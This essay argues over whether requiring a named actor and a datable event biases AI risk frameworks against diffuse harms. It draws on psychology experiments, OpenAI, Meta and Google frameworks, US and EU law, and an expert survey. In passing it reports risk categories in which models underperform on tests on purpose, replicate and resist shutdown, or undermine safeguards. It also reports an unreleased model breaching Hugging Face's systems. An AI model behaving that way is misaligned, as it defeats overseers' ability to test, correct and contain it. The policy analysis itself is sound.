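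People underestimated the damage from the drought only slightly. Nearly all of the error came from overestimating the damage from the deliberate shortage. But a funder that divided a fixed budget in proportion to the two average estimates would still give 65 percent of it to the deliberate shortage, although both shortages did the same damage.

Ames and Fiske attribute the effect to a desire to blame. They argue that people who want to punish a wrongdoer build a case against him, partly by exaggerating what he did. In studies where the same person caused harm either on purpose or by accident, participants' desire to blame, condemn and punish him statistically accounted for the whole effect. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* notes that the same analysis was not possible for the drought, since nobody was responsible for the lack of rain. The explanation is therefore untested in the case that most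 resembles a diffuse harm.

Another possible explanation, besides blame, is that people may believe deliberate acts affect others more strongly. The experiment with electric shocks suggests that this is sometimes true. *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, by Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher, found that people expected a video to provoke stronger reactions in others if they had chosen it themselves than if a computer had picked it at random. They expected this of pleasant videos as well as unpleasant ones, and a pleasant video gives no reason to blame anyone. The belief that deliberate acts have stronger effects could explain the ratings of the pay cut, but it is harder to see how it would make people add up a list of prices wrongly.

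Ames and Fiske suggested that governments may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, compared with global warming and malnutrition, because intent makes the first two look larger than they are. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has compared reactions to terrorism and climate change in a similar way. Ames and Fiske's guess is reasonable, but their participants were estimating losses of a few thousand dollars from a list they had seen for a moment. Government staff have more time and can calculate the totals. They are more likely to misjudge losses when nobody has a list to add up, as is usual with warnings about AI.

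### Judges and lawyers show the effect too

Experts might be less susceptible. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people with no legal training. The judges had worked in criminal law for 19 years on average, and the attorneys for 13. All participants read short stories in which one person harmed another, deliberately in half the stories and accidentally in the other half. The harms in both halves covered the same range, from damaged property to death. Participants rated how harmful each action was on a scale from 1 to 9.

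All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe. Judges and attorneys rated the accidental harms as less severe than laypeople did, but rated the intentional harms about the same. Baez and colleagues take this as a sign that legal expertise reduces bias, because the experts were readier to make allowances for an accident. This makes sense for the punishment ratings, which showed the same pattern, since the law punishes people partly for what they intended. But the severity ratings suggest that the experts were more biased than the laypeople. The two sets of harms were equally bad, so an unbiased rater would have scored them equally, and the experts' scores were further apart than the laypeople's.

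The experts may have had good reasons for this. Baez and colleagues suggest that legal training might teach people to count the extra distress that victims of deliberate harm suffer. Also, the question was about how harmful the *action* was, and some participants may have thought it was partly about the person's conduct. But the study doesn't support the hope that professional experience makes people judge the size of a harm separately from the intent behind it. If safety researchers with a background in computer security have learned to look for an attacker, they could have the same difficulty, though nobody seems to have tested them.

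Li, Jiang and Liu had argued that diffuse harms escape notice partly because a catastrophe is easier to picture than a slow change. Baez and colleagues also tested the effect of vividness, giving half their participants gruesome descriptions of the injuries and the other half plain ones. The gruesome language led laypeople to condemn the actions more strongly, but it had no effect on judges or attorneys, and it did not change how severe any group thought the harm was. This is slight evidence against the idea that graphic detail alone makes a harm look larger. It is weak evidence about diffuse harms, because even the plain stories described a definite injury to a definite person.

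### The last person in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that people who classify AI risks look at the last step in a causal chain and neglect the conditions that led to it. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, tested something similar in four studies of crimes involving two people. In the first, 90 people in Britain read about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman. Ben attacks her, and she dies. Participants divided 100 points of causal responsibility between the two men, giving Ben 58.4 on average and Adam 41.6. They also thought Ben slightly more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment, although criminal law in Britain and the United States does not treat the person who carries out a killing as worse than the person who orders it.

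In the fourth study, 384 participants judged the attacker to be more of a cause than the instigator, even though they recognised that the instigator was harder to replace. They estimated a 14.8 percent chance that the victim would have died anyway without the instigator, and a 22.6 percent chance without the attacker. They also thought that an instigator whose first choice refused would probably have asked someone else. This preference for the last agent therefore did not come from thinking that he mattered more to the outcome.

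This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint, with some limits. With a split of 58 to 42, participants were far from ignoring the earlier agent. The gap also depended on what the instigator wanted. In their third study, of 136 people, Cheung and colleagues varied whether each man meant to kill the victim or only to hurt her. When the instigator wanted her dead, participants did not rate the two men significantly differently. In the larger fourth study, the gap shrank in that condition but did not disappear.

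People may therefore be especially likely to overlook an earlier contributor who means no harm, and most contributors to a diffuse harm fit that description. Unlike Adam, a hospital manager who stops training people to check AI advice doesn't want anyone hurt. But the result comes from a case with two conspirators, and applying it to a harm that arises across thousands of offices is a large extrapolation.

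Cheung and colleagues also tested longer causal chains. In their second study, with 256 people, one version of the story has Veronica survive the attack with a damaged leg and later die when the injury makes her fall down a flight of stairs. Averaged over this and two other stories, participants judged both men to be less of a cause when there was an extra step. That effect would make it harder to warn people about harms with many steps. In the fourth study, however, the extra step made no significant difference to judgements of cause, blame or punishment, and only made the death seem less foreseeable.

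The four studies concern who is responsible for a harm that everyone has already noticed, so they leave open whether people overlook harms that have no last agent. None of them measured how bad people thought the outcome was.

### Detailed stories and named causes

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

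Critics of the experiment have suggested that people misunderstand the question, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of mistake in a version for physicians. Many of the physicians had judged that a patient was more likely to have both a rare symptom and a common one than to have the rare one. Collins recounts in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that they asked 62 physicians whether they had taken the question to be about a patient with only the rare symptom, and 60 said they had not. Another 24 physicians discussed their answers as a group and did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

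The effect does not appear with every description. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a 2021 attempt by Chandrashekar and colleagues that found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character called James.

In the experiment most relevant to threat models, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters in 1982 about the coming year. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version and so could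 not notice the inconsistency, just as a funder who receives a single proposal has no other version to compare it with.

Adding an actor and an event made an outcome seem more probable, so a reviewer who insists on both could overestimate the risks that pass. But a person warning of a diffuse harm can also tell a detailed story. A story about a wrong dosing rule that nobody is left to notice might seem more probable than the bare claim that reliance on AI will harm patients. The effect would favour discrete harms only if their stories were easier to tell or more convincing, which these experiments did not examine.

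Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight to London. People offered an average of $14.12 for a policy that covered death from terrorism and $12.03 for one that covered death from any cause, even though the second policy also covers terrorism and so is worth at least as much. They offered $10.31 for a policy that covered mechanical failure, so the offers for the two narrow policies added up to about twice the offer for the one that covered everything.

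People may have offered more for terrorism cover than for mechanical-failure cover because terrorism has a culprit and they fear deliberate harm more, or because bombs came to mind more easily than engine faults. The paper appeared only five years after a bomb destroyed a passenger jet over Lockerbie in Scotland. The comparison with full cover is more informative. Naming a cause made people willing to pay more, even when the cause was mechanical failure, for which they offered nearly as much as for full cover. An applicant who asks for money to prevent "loss of human oversight by any route" may be at a disadvantage because of this effect, and can partly avoid it by naming some of the routes.

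In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied causes that are not named. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can fail. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and so on, and a final branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Some received a shortened tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

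People with the full tree had put 39 percent of failures in those three branches and 7.8 percent under "all other problems". People with the shortened tree should therefore have put about 47 percent under "all other problems", but they put 14 percent there. Of the 39 points from the missing branches, they added about six to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake, and telling people to think about what might be missing helped only a little.

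Of these results, this one seems to give critics their most plausible explanation of how a screening rule could cause neglect. Suppose a safety team leaves a diffuse harm off its list because the harm has no actor, and colleagues later use the list to decide where to spend money. They may treat the harm as small even though nobody judged it to be small and nobody involved is prejudiced against diffuse harms. Adding a line for "other risks" would do little to prevent this.

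The same thing would happen to a discrete harm missing from the list, so the bias comes from the list and depends on which risks the rule keeps off it. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it was presented as two branches. A list with separate entries for biological, chemical and computer attacks, but only one for "societal harms", could mislead readers in this way even if it left nothing out.

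### Do headlines about extinction crowd out other worries?

A simpler possibility is that attention is limited, so whatever one risk gains another might lose. Critics of the concern with human extinction, including the editors of *Nature* in 2023, say it distracts from the harms AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which limits their freedom to choose the most striking result afterwards.

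In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

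If the distraction theory is right, people who read about existential threats should have become less worried about immediate harms. The table shows how much their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's. The *p*-values, adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, show how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance alone. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

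| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the theory predicts. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, but would have been clearly significant without it. The June experiment, which had more participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi's figures for June are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points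 to a rise of about 0.4, so they are hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in May.

The headlines did increase worries about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. But participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. The immediate harms that worried them most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which are largely diffuse, so members of the public don't seem to need a culprit or a date to worry about AI.

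This is good evidence against one simple form of the distraction theory. It also weakens, but doesn't refute, the second of the three claims behind the charge of bias, that attention follows the concreteness requirement. A participant could give every risk a high rating, while a funder who spends more on one risk has less for the others. Reading five headlines once is also different from years of news coverage. And the experiments compared existential risks with immediate ones, which is not the same as comparing diffuse harms with discrete ones. An existential risk can build up slowly, as Kasirzadeh argued, and a deepfake that ruins one person's reputation is an immediate harm with a culprit and a date.

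### An experiment that would test the charge

All these experiments vary the harm, the story or the news, but not the rule that a reviewer has to apply. No published experiment appears to impose a concreteness requirement on expert reviewers and record what they then reject. There is therefore no direct experimental test of the first claim behind the charge of bias, that the requirement screens out diffuse harms more often than equally large discrete ones.

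Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would recruit people who already decide which AI risks deserve work, such as grant reviewers and members of safety teams, and give each of them 16 short written warnings. The warnings would form eight pairs, each matching a discrete harm with a diffuse one that has the same expected toll and evidence of the same quality. Independent experts would check each pairing beforehand. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network could be paired with the slow loss of staff who can check AI advice. Participants could fund work on only six of the 16 warnings.

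The researchers would plant a serious flaw in half the warnings of each kind, such as a cited study that found the opposite of what the warning claims. They could then count missed risks and false alarms separately for each kind of harm. They would need these counts to tell whether a reviewer who rejected more diffuse warnings was biased or merely careful.

The researchers would randomly assign each reviewer one of four sets of instructions. The first group would choose the most important risks. The second would fund only warnings that named an actor and an event that could be dated, the third only those that gave a causal pathway, and the fourth only those that proposed a measurement. Every reviewer would also estimate the probability and size of each harm.

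Suppose that reviewers with no special instructions funded 50 percent of the sound discrete warnings and 45 percent of the sound diffuse ones. If reviewers who had to ask for an actor and an event funded 60 and 20 percent, that requirement would have widened the gap from 5 points to 40. If reviewers who had to ask for a pathway funded 52 and 46 percent, that requirement would have had almost no effect on funding for diffuse warnings. Given both results, critics would be right to object to requiring an actor and an event but wrong to object to requiring a pathway. If the gap were 40 points under every set of instructions, the cause would be the reviewers' own habits, and removing the requirements would not help.

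Some of the result under the second set of instructions would follow from the rule itself, because a reviewer who obeys a rule to fund only warnings with a named actor will reject every warning without one. The experiment would be more informative about how strictly experts apply the rule when they can see that a harm is large, and whether the rule changes their estimates. If reviewers who had to look for an actor also judged the diffuse harms to be smaller or less probable than other reviewers did, they would be wrongly treating the lack of someone to blame as a sign of less danger. The rule might also help reviewers find the planted flaws, which would be evidence in its favor that no existing experiment provides.

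A funder could run a simpler version on its own applicants. It would send half of them a form that asks who would cause the harm and when, send the other half a form without those questions, and compare the proposals. This would show how applicants adapt to what a funder asks for, which the first experiment misses. Some people who worry about a diffuse harm might not apply. Others might add a cyberattack to the end of their scenario so that they could name a culprit and a date.

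## What AI safety frameworks and laws leave out

Several AI developers and legislatures have put a concreteness requirement in writing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. These frameworks and laws show which harms meet a written requirement and what happens to the rest, but not how anyone weighed one risk against another in private.

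### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules for deciding which risks to cover. If a capability creates a risk that meets five criteria, OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, tests new models for it and prepares safeguards. OpenAI has promised not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Three categories qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research).

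The table matches each criterion to the closest of the four demands. The last column applies each criterion to the hypothetical case of hospitals and other offices that slowly lose the ability to check AI advice.

| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | Nearest demand | Slow reliance on AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway to severe harm | Pathway | Met in outline |
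| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the danger | Measurement | Not met: the danger depends on the staff as well as the model |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | Possibly met, in total |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could bring about in the same way with the tools of 2021 | Actor, in part | Possibly met, because of the scale |
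| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Event, in part | Doubtful: ministries could train new checkers |

OpenAI's measurability criterion asks for tests of what a model can do, which is narrower than asking for measurement in general. The planted-error test would measure the danger well, but it tests the staff rather than the model. If two hospitals used the same model and only one had kept its trained checkers, the other would be in much more danger, and no test of the model could detect the difference.

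OpenAI's severity criterion covers some diffuse harms. It sets no time limit and doesn't require deaths to happen together, so 5,000 deaths spread over ten years and a thousand hospitals would count. But it counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A country whose citizens stopped trusting any source of news might suffer none of these for years, or none that anyone could add up.

The last criterion comes closest to requiring that a harm be an event, although a slow harm can still meet it if it is permanent. It is fair to set a stricter bar for harms that might be corrected later, but OpenAI asks only whether a feasible remedy exists, not whether anyone would notice that it was needed.

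None of the five criteria requires a "threat actor", which OpenAI mentions only as one respect in which an outcome might be new, along with its scale and cost. But OpenAI does assume an actor when it chooses safeguards, which it designs against a malicious user or a misaligned model. It describes these as two of the main ways a risk can become real, and its tests are meant to approximate what an adversary could get out of the model. The procedure has no obvious step for a harm that arises when well-meaning people use an aligned model.

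### A tracked risk with no attacker

AI self-improvement is the strongest counter-evidence in the framework. A model reaches the High threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One sign of the next threshold, Critical, is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months. OpenAI worries that new risks could then appear faster than its staff can identify them. It calls the acceleration "hard-to-track" and its consequences "hard-to-predict". This threat model has no attacker and no event with a specific date, and part of the danger is that people can no longer notice what is going wrong, as in the hospitals.

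However, the cause of this risk lies largely within one company, which can measure the speed of its own research and stop its training runs. OpenAI's choice shows that a risk can meet the criteria without a specific culprit or date, but not that a risk with thousands of contributors could meet them.

OpenAI also has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these, so a capability with a vague threat model can get more study instead of being rejected. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are on this list because OpenAI cannot fully study them without access to classified information. The other four categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, and undermining safeguards.

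This weakens the charge of bias, because OpenAI kept some risks that it couldn't yet specify. But all five entries concern either weapons or models that act on their own or deceive their overseers, and none is a slow harm to institutions or public knowledge. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same revision and didn't add it to the second list.

### What happened to persuasion

Before April 2025, OpenAI assessed its models for the risk that they could manipulate people, for example by helping to swing an election. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer do so before releasing a model. OpenAI said that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed, though it pointed to its definition of severe harm.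 Propaganda that changes the result of an election may kill nobody directly, and its cost in dollars is hard to estimate.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a weapon. Persuasion can also be useful, as in research at Cornell and MIT where conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Others objected to the change, including Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes. She said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. She identifies a weakness in testing models alone, because the same persuasive ability may do far more damage in one setting than in another.

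Researchers can measure some of the effects of AI manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI explicitly told to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or no AI. They then measure attitudes again, along with behaviour, to see how well manipulation works, and they also look at how readily the model attempts it. This meets the demand for measurement for one model's effect on one person over a short period, but not for the effect of several models on a country's politics over ten years.

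The subject came back a year later as harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It sets out tiers of increasing capability for all but manipulation, where it notes only that the approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

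Immaturity can't be the whole reason for the missing tiers, because OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and still published three of them. OpenAI's preference for monitoring is a better explanation, since an influence campaign may leave traces in how people use a model even if no test could have predicted it.

The new definition is also narrower. OpenAI now describes the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and lists influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples, all of which have someone behind them. The assistant that Li, Jiang and Liu described, which gradually encourages a user to distrust other people, doesn't clearly fit this definition, because nobody is running a campaign. Legal duties brought persuasion back into OpenAI's risk documents, mainly in a form that meets the demand for an identifiable actor.

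In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would further "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but it had apparently published no successor by early December. The company said it was tightening its safeguards because of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems.

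OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. This is some evidence for the second claim behind the charge of bias, that money follows the requirement. Evidence that a model might have crossed the threshold for a tracked risk led to expensive action. The breach would probably have led to much of the same action without a framework, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the response.

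### Meta's criteria and Google's structural risks

OpenAI says it based its criteria partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025. Meta also required outcomes to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Its plausibility criterion was stricter than OpenAI's because it required both a causal pathway and at least one threat scenario that Meta could simulate. Meta applied the criteria to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons, which are much easier to simulate than twenty years of change in a hospital system.

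Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. If a model falls below all of these levels, Google treats the risk as acceptable for the purposes of the framework. This works well when the missing capability is what prevents the harm, but less well for reliance on AI advice, where offices stop training people to check it because it is usually right. A better model could make that problem worse without gaining any ability that looks dangerous.

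Unlike OpenAI's 2025 framework, Google's includes a level for harmful manipulation, though the level is exploratory and covers only misuse. It applies to a model that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google recommends the same security against theft for such a model as for one that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It argues against more expensive security because the harm would have "lower velocity" and society could defend itself. Google therefore openly treats slowness as a reason for less protection, although it did not recommend less security for manipulation than for the other forms of misuse.

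Google's April 2026 revision also added lower levels for harms that are significant but not severe. It added one for weapons and one for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation. The revision allows for more levels as Google's threat modelling develops. A company can thus lower its severity threshold for some risks but leave it unchanged for others until it has a better threat model.

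The technical plan by Shah and colleagues sets structural risks aside. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of the plan, gives examples of these risks, including AI companions distorting genuine relationships, worse public information, and the gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions. Google's framework mentions structural risks in connection with AI that speeds up AI research, which could reduce society's ability to manage risks of every kind. As with OpenAI's self-improvement category, the framework covers a broad social danger when that danger depends on a capability the company can observe in its own laboratories.

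### The single incident in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. These conditions don't always require a human culprit, because the model's own actions can meet them.

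Suppose uncorrected AI advice kills 10,000 hospital patients over ten years, one at a time. Those deaths would meet OpenAI's severity criterion but not California's definition, because no incident kills more than one person. Yet California's definition would cover a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that killed 51 people, which is far below OpenAI's threshold.

New York's RAISE Act shows that removing the words "single incident" would not be enough. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 omitted them and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But it required the harm to come through a weapon of the same kinds or through largely autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person committed it. The hospital deaths would not have met that requirement either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that legislators would bring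 it closer to California's law, and the final text largely follows California's definition of catastrophic risk.

Lawmakers have a reason to want definite events, because rules about them are easier to enforce. A company can't report an incident within a fixed number of days if nobody can tell when it began, and a court can't easily punish a company for contributing to a trend. But SB 53 also makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and a regulator can check that they have done so without proving that anyone has suffered harm. Enforceability is therefore a much better explanation for why the reporting rules require a definite event than for why the definition of which risks to assess requires one. American regulators already limit chemicals whose individual victims they could never identify, as Douglas described.

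European law covers a wider range of harms. The EU's AI Act counts foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" as possible systemic risks. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, requires signatories to assess the same four areas that OpenAI lists, including harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health, the environment and democratic processes, as well as risks from the concentration of power. The Code says that a risk may grow with the number of people a model reaches, and many diffuse harms become large in this way.

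So far the wider wording has had a limited effect on what one major developer publishes. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with the Code, and the framework names only the four compulsory areas. The company may have considered others and decided that they did not qualify. Still, this suggests that developers are more likely to address a harm when it is on a compulsory list than when they are only invited to think broadly. That would be consistent with the experiment in which people underestimated the causes missing from a diagram.

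### What experts worry about

The frameworks' omissions matter little if the omitted risks are mostly small. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides estimates that help check whether they are. It reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and may then revise. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause various levels of harm by 2030, judging only the risks within their expertise. The highest level, catastrophic, included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

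The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The business-as-usual estimates assume no additional measures against AI risks, while those in the next column assume pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for the experts' average.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures | Tracked by OpenAI in 2025? |
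|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | Mostly, but not persuasion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | Mostly |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | No |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | No |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% | No |

The three risks that OpenAI doesn't track are the more diffuse ones. The experts gave them lower chances of catastrophe than the other two, but the ranges overlap, and their average severity scores were almost the same, from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. With pragmatic measures, the experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent for environmental harm and for the combination of inequality and unemployment. If these judgements are roughly right, the framework leaves out some serious risks.

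These numbers need to be read with caution because Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated forecasts. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, which they may have chosen because they already thought those risks were serious. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a diffuse economic harm can count as "catastrophic" on this scale while being far less serious than a million deaths. Nobody knows how much the experts based their ratings of inequality on financial losses, or their ratings of weapons on deaths.

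The survey describes competition as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. The eventual harm might be a cyberattack or a loss of control, which the frameworks do cover, so adding the 16.6 percent for competition to the 21 percent for weapons would count some disasters twice. A framework that tests every model for dangerous capabilities partly protects against the consequences of a race, but a race can also weaken that protection. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

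The survey gives mixed support to worries about reliance on AI advice. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 risks when all the experts picked the three that concerned them most, but twentieth when experts in the field rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because risks outside people's own expertise are more salient to them, or because the severity scale doesn't capture some of their concerns. On the first interpretation, people overestimate this diffuse harm when they know less about it, the opposite of what critics of concreteness would expect. But the estimates only run to 2030, when a process that takes twenty years would hardly have begun.

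### Slow harms and incident databases

Better records might eventually show whether the experts are right, but databases of AI incidents also limit what can be recorded. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports and other published accounts, defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" implicating an AI system. Each entry has a date and fields for the system's developer, its deployer and the people it harmed. If a patient dies after a hospital follows wrong AI advice, an editor can record the death, but there is no obvious way to record that the last person who could have caught the mistake had retired, even if that retirement made a thousand such deaths more likely.

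The rules are more flexible in practice than they sound. The database's first entry concerns unsuitable videos on YouTube's app for children. This was a recurring problem rather than one event, but the editors gave it a date anyway. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, explicitly includes a "series of events" in its definition of an AI incident. The definition also covers indirect causes and harm to communities. A diffuse harm can therefore qualify, but the OECD's monitor finds incidents by searching the news, so it can miss harms that lack a specific event for journalists to report.

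An incident count is therefore poor evidence that slow harms are rare. If a database holds 500 entries about deepfakes and none about lost skills, the difference may reflect how often each harm occurs or how people collect the reports. Researchers could find out which by repeating the same survey each year, for instance the planted-error test in a fixed group of hospitals. The results would be more like a public health statistic than an accident report.

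### Other explanations for the gaps

Companies may also leave diffuse harms out of their frameworks for reasons unrelated to concreteness. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered in a comment to Goldman and Kahn whether OpenAI had dropped persuasion because it was chasing revenue. Commercial interest alone doesn't explain OpenAI's other choices well, since the company tracks self-improvement, which could be extremely valuable to it, and has delayed its own training because of a tracked cyber risk. A better explanation may be that companies are more likely to track risks that threaten them directly. A model that breaks into computers can damage the company that built it, while the harm from worse public debate falls almost entirely on other people. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about developers who pay for precautions that benefit society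 at large. None of this proves a motive, and the published documents couldn't prove one either.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind give a different reason, that a developer has limited power over social outcomes. This is convincing for the hospitals, because a health ministry can require trained checkers and an AI company can't. It is less convincing for an assistant that encourages a lonely user's suspicions, because the developer decides how the assistant replies and what it remembers. It is weaker still for a race between developers, because each company chooses its own speed, although one that slows down alone may lose a great deal and change little.

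The experts' answers partly support this distinction. They rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all 24 risks, but gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a similar share of responsibility. They thought pragmatic measures, involving governments as well as companies, could cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half and from the centralisation of power by about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating may reflect developers' duty to act more than their ability to succeed alone.

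The best defence of OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of its framework is that other policies cover it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and to its investigations of misuse. OpenAI also mentions research on users' emotional well-being and support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. Google also describes its framework as one part of a larger set of safety practices. Counting only the categories in these frameworks would therefore overstate the neglect of diffuse harms.

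The other policies don't restrict release in the same way, though. If a model reaches the High threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI has promised to hold it back until the safeguards are good enough. The 2025 framework sets no such threshold for persuasion. Investigators can close the account of someone who runs a propaganda campaign, but there is no such person to find when millions of ordinary conversations each change a user's views a little.

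## Tobacco: harm shown in populations before any single death could be attributed

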